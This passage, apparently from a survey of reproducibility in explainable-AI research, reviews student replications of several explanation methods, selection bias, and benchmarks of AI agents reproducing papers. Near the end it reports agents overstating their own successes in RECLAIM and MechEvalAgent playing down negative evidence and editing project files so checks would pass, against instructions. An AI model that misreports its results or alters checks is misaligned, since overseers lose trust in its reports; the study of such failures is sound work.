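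Instructors choose 10 to 15 papers in advance. Each must have at least one public dataset and experiments that run on a single graphics processor, and three or four students must be able to rebuild the method within the month. These rules exclude methods that work only with very large models or private data. They also favour small versions of an experiment and few training runs. The LICO studies had similar limits, since neither team had the resources to train on full ImageNet. A month also leaves little time to get answers from the original authors.

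Several groups work on the same paper, usually with the same teaching assistant, and in the first year they met in the same tutorials. So two reports on one paper can share a misunderstanding even if the groups write separate code. This may apply to the two LICO teams, which were both in Amsterdam.

Peer review then filters the reports. According to Lucic and colleagues, reviewers mainly rejected reports that covered only a fraction of the original work or offered no new insight. One reviewer complained that a team had failed to reproduce the results without establishing whether its setup or its code was the cause. Another objected that a report "doesn't go above and beyond the reproduction". Such objections count against both unexplained failures and plain confirmations, so the overall bias could go either way.

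The bias could also be large. Suppose that 15 of the 30 Amsterdam reports had confirmed their paper and 15 had not. If reviewers accepted 40% of the failures and 20% of the confirmations, 6 of the 9 published reports would be failures. If those acceptance rates were reversed, 3 of the 9 would be. The true failure rate would be 50% in both cases, but the rate among published reports would be 67% in the first and 33% in the second.

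### Five more methods

The Amsterdam course also led to *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post about four students' attempt to rebuild a design from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). *On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, 2024), by another Amsterdam team, tested a way of making a trained network use named concepts. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025), from KTH in Stockholm, retested maps that show why a classifier chose one class over another. *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"* (Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues, 2023) examined explanations for models that learn without labels.

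PGExplainer explains graph networks, which process items joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds in a molecule. Luo, Cheng and colleagues proposed it in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020). Its code page lists two reproduction reports, with a warning that one used different graph networks from the original. *GNNX-BENCH*, a benchmark by Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), compared PGExplainer with other explainers under the same conditions.

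| Method | Trains the model? | Original claim | Outcome | Stated cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining networks | Yes | Accurate predictions with understandable, faithful and stable explanations | Accuracy similar, but good explanations rare and stability more costly | Concepts overlap and mix several features; no cause given for the cost |
| Post-hoc concept bottlenecks | Only a new final classifier | Accuracy preserved, no labelled concepts needed, model editable | Editing failed; the other two claims generally held | None for editing; some details and code were missing |
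| Class-contrastive maps | No | Maps show what separates the likeliest classes | Scores similar, heat maps different | Probably the way the maps were drawn |
| PGExplainer | No | More accurate explanations than older methods, by up to 24.7% | Kosan and colleagues found no explainer best on every dataset | None; the benchmark used other tests |
| Label-free explanations | No | Five claims, including that features ranked important affect the model more than random ones | The online summary by Papp and colleagues gives no verdicts | – |

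The two methods that involve training show a similar pattern. Their accuracy results largely replicated, but a claim about what people could do with the explanations did not.

A self-explaining network breaks its input into a few learned concepts and adds up their contributions to each class:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its importance for the class. For a handwritten 9, roundness might be present at 0.8 with importance 2, and slant at 0.5 with importance −1. The score for "9" is then 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The problem is that the importances depend on the picture too, so they may change abruptly when the picture barely changes. An extra loss discourages this:

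$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \Big\lVert \nabla_x f - \sum_i \theta_i \nabla_x h_i \Big\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i h_i \nabla_x \theta_i \Big\rVert$$

The second form follows from the product rule. The easiest way to make it zero is to hold the importances constant, but the network then becomes a fixed weighted sum of its concepts and loses much of its flexibility, so some drop in accuracy is unsurprising. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported a drop, but the students found a significantly larger one.

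When training did not push hard for stability, accuracy came close to the original. The code page for *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* lists accuracies of 98.9% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 80.9% on COMPAS (a table of personal data). The students point out that both datasets are easy, so these figures do not show that the design can match the best ordinary networks. They also had trouble finding examples whose explanations made sense, a judgement of plausibility that they made by eye. They had written their own code because the public version was unofficial and seemed to have a major bug, and they warn that it would be unfair to call the original results invalid on this evidence.

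A post-hoc concept bottleneck replaces a trained network's final classifier. The rest of the network stays frozen and turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A new layer measures how well the embedding matches each of a set of named concepts, and a new classifier predicts the label from these matches. The directions that represent the concepts can come from example pictures or from CLIP's text encoder, which needs no labelled examples. If the network has learned to rely on snow, deleting "snow" from the new classifier should improve it on pictures with other backgrounds.

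That editing step failed in Midavaine and colleagues' tests. In one experiment, deleting a misleading concept changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%. In a user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% when people chose which concepts to delete, to 74.1% when the choice was random, and to 74.7% when an algorithm chose. People did no better than random choice, so their understanding of the concepts gave no advantage.

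The team's extension to sound recordings gives mixed support for the claim that accuracy is preserved. On a set of city sounds, the best version scored 60.3%, compared with 61.3% for the original network. On another set of sounds, it scored 41.0%, compared with 67.0%. Midavaine and colleagues conclude that the extension supports the claim, but the 26-point loss on the second set is hard to describe as preserved accuracy.

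Even preserved accuracy would not show that the concepts mean anything, because random directions in their place can give the same predictions. If the embedding $x$ has $d$ numbers and the matrix $C$ contains $d$ random directions, $C$ almost certainly has an inverse. Any linear classifier $v$ on the embedding can then be rewritten as a classifier on the random "concepts":

$$v^{T}x = (v^{T}C^{-1})\,(Cx)$$

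The predictions are identical, although the concepts are meaningless. The random cues in visual question answering exposed the same problem.

Concept names can also be wrong. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman and colleagues (2025) studied a related method that finds concepts inside a network and then names them. Many active neurons did not seem to match their assigned names, which the team treats as a lack of faithfulness. A better way of matching neurons to names made the concepts easier for people to interpret but slightly lowered accuracy.

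Class-contrastive maps leave the model alone. An ordinary map for "wolf" shows everything that raises the score for "wolf", even if it raises the score for "husky" just as much. The contrastive version subtracts the maps of the other classes, weighted by how probable they are:

$$\phi^{t}_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^{t} - \sum_{s \ne t} \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\,\phi^{s}$$

Suppose the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.60, "husky" 0.36 and "lorry" 0.04, so the weights for husky and lorry are 0.9 and 0.1. Snow adds 2 to the scores for both wolf and husky. The muzzle adds 1 to wolf and subtracts 1 from husky. Neither changes the score for lorry. The ordinary wolf map gives snow 2 and the muzzle 1, while the contrastive map gives snow 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and the muzzle 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. For gradient maps, the contrastive result is proportional to the gradient of the class's probability, so it doesn't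 require a separate calculation for each class.

Eriksson and colleagues obtained scores similar to those in the original paper. In one test on pictures with two plausible classes, they kept only the regions that a map marked as favouring the second most likely class. That class's share of the probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. When one class clearly dominated, the two kinds of map did about equally well at supporting it. They point out that the contrastive map's larger gain in the first case is unsurprising, because the test measures probability and the map comes from the gradient of probability. Rao and colleagues' Energy loss had a similar advantage on the pointing game.

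Eriksson and colleagues had to correct errors in the paper to reproduce its scores. One equation was wrong, and the paper gave the limit on changes to each pixel as 0.001, although the original experiments had used 0.003. The team learned this only by contacting the authors. Their heat maps never looked like the originals. The negative areas were much larger, and the paper did not explain how to draw the maps. The paper also did not link to any code, though the team later found a repository that contained some of it.

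PGExplainer trains a separate network to explain an existing one, which stays unchanged. Luo and colleagues tested it on graphs whose labels depend on a small built-in pattern, and counted an explanation as accurate if it picked out that pattern. This test has the same weakness as comparing a saliency map with a box around the object, because the network being explained may have learned to rely on something else.

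Kosan and colleagues instead tested whether the selected part of a graph was enough to preserve the prediction. They compared seven explainers on this test and found that the best one depended on the dataset. They also found that explainers trained with different seeds gave different explanations of the same network. They measured agreement by dividing the number of links that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. Two explanations of six links each, with four in common, would score 4/8, or 0.5. A method that only explains a model therefore also needs repeated runs if it involves training.

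### Why these cases give no failure rate

The main obstacle to estimating a failure rate for explanation research is that the papers people try to replicate aren't a random sample. The Amsterdam instructors chose papers that were feasible to replicate, and other teams choose papers they find interesting, promising or suspicious. Nobody knows how many attempts ended without a published report.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The reproductions of self-explaining networks, concept bottlenecks and class-contrastive maps all recovered similar headline figures, so the failure rate judged by those figures is 0%. But none of them matched the original in every respect, so a rule that requires a full match gives 100%. Counting claims instead of papers does not solve this, because a paper with many modest comparisons would count for more than a paper with one ambitious claim. Midavaine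 and colleagues divided their paper into three claims, for example, while Rao and colleagues' study of model guidance made ten.

Teams can also disagree about the same claim, as they did about XRec's injected embeddings. A reproduction with one run per version may miss a small but real gain, and counting that result as a failure would give it the same weight as a result from ten runs.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 attempted machine learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. That rate covers only papers that someone had chosen to attempt, and it is not specific to papers about explanations.

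### What AI agents add

AI agents could reduce the selection problem, because they make it affordable to retest papers that no student or researcher would choose. Salunkhe and colleagues built RECLAIM to measure how well agents do this. They drew 100 papers from a sample of 1,000 presented at NeurIPS in 2025. For each paper, they fixed in advance one result to recover, how close the agent had to get, and a limit on computing time. They sorted the papers into three tiers according to what the original authors had released:

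| Tier | Released material | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code | 33 | 15% |

Four agents attempted each paper once. A separate language model checked the logs and outputs to see whether the agent had produced its reported number by running the experiment. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders. It confirmed 73 successes in 400 attempts, or 18%. The agents had reported 128 successes, so their self-assessments are unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the check confirmed only 10.

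The tiers contain about equal numbers of papers, but papers at real conferences are not spread evenly across them. Of the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues could classify, 33% belonged in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. If the tiers were weighted by these shares, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, would recover about 30% of the results. The experiment left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so it does not show what the most capable current models can do.

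Most failed runs provide little evidence about whether the paper's result holds. The agent's most common mistake, in 63 runs, was to rewrite the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 runs it carried out the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong piece of released material. Others failed during software installation or produced no number. Only 76 of the roughly 300 failed runs with a recorded cause followed the method faithfully and still missed the target.

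Unsuccessful runs used an average of 29% of their allowed computing time, so most of those agents stopped early and lack of time was rarely the problem. Agents ran the paper's original main program in 58 of 73 successful runs, compared with 160 of 299 unsuccessful ones. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they first checked it against a figure in the paper.

Some mismatches began in the released files, which for seven papers had different settings from the paper itself. An agent that runs such a release correctly may be testing something other than the published method. Human teams have faced the same problem, with a missing minus sign in LICO's code and the wrong pixel limit for class-contrastive maps.

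### How much a failed run proves

A failure is informative only if the agent would probably have succeeded with a sound paper. Suppose that 80% of papers report sound results, and that an agent recovers half of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. It then succeeds on 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41% of papers, the best rate in the Run tier. After a failure, the probability that the paper is sound is

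$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.59} \approx 0.68$$

In the Run example, the agent's failure lowers the probability that the result is sound only from 80% to 68%. With the Reimplement tier's 15% success rate and the same assumptions about unsound papers, a failure would lower it only to 78%. Failure by a careful human team that recovers 90% of sound results would lower it to about 30%. An agent's success is more informative than its failure, and in the Run example it raises the probability to 98%, provided the check has ruled out copied numbers.

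The percentages of sound and unsound papers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce the same papers on the same computers. Even for the 76 runs that followed the method and missed the target, they cannot tell whether the cause was an agent's error, a difference in seeds or hardware, or an error in the paper. Failures by different agents on the same paper are not independent evidence, because one missing detail can make them all fail.

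People still have to investigate a reported failure. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a 2026 challenge to reproduce ICML conference papers. The organisers told the automated judge not to trust the agents' own verdicts, and they rechecked every claim that an agent had shown a paper to be wrong.

### Checking interpretability research by running it

An agent can be more useful for finding specific faults in a paper than for deciding whether the paper is right. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which checks research in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to identify the internal parts of a model that carry out a task. The agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the code runs and reproduces the results, and whether the findings extend to new models or data.

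They tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, half replicating known results and half answering open questions, and people had written the other 10. Human experts worked through the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its agreement with the experts was above 80% on each type of check, but fell to about 45% on average when MechEvalAgent could not see or run the code.

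Running the code exposed problems that could not be seen in the written report. One project gave a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun produced 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and this limit was not disclosed. In another project, the research agent had identified a circuit, a set of internal parts that supposedly handles unanswerable questions. Disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was especially important. The human experts had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

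Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this is not a failure rate for interpretability research. Two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, and the checks include minor matters such as repeated code. The scoring is also strict. MechEvalAgent examined each project three times, and one negative verdict was enough to fail a check. If each examination had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a given check, and the errors were independent, a project with five checks would have a 54% chance of wrongly failing at least one.

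The 20 problems that only people found included errors of interpretation. For example, one report presented an effect of +0.13 as an average over a whole task, when it came from a single translation exercise. The comparison with human reviewers also has limits, because only one expert reviewed each project and all three experts co-wrote the study.

MechEvalAgent also made the kind of mistake it was supposed to detect. In early tests, it sometimes played down negative evidence or, despite instructions not to, edited a project's files so that a check would pass. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. It still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy and rerun exactly, and those results no longer applied to the original project.
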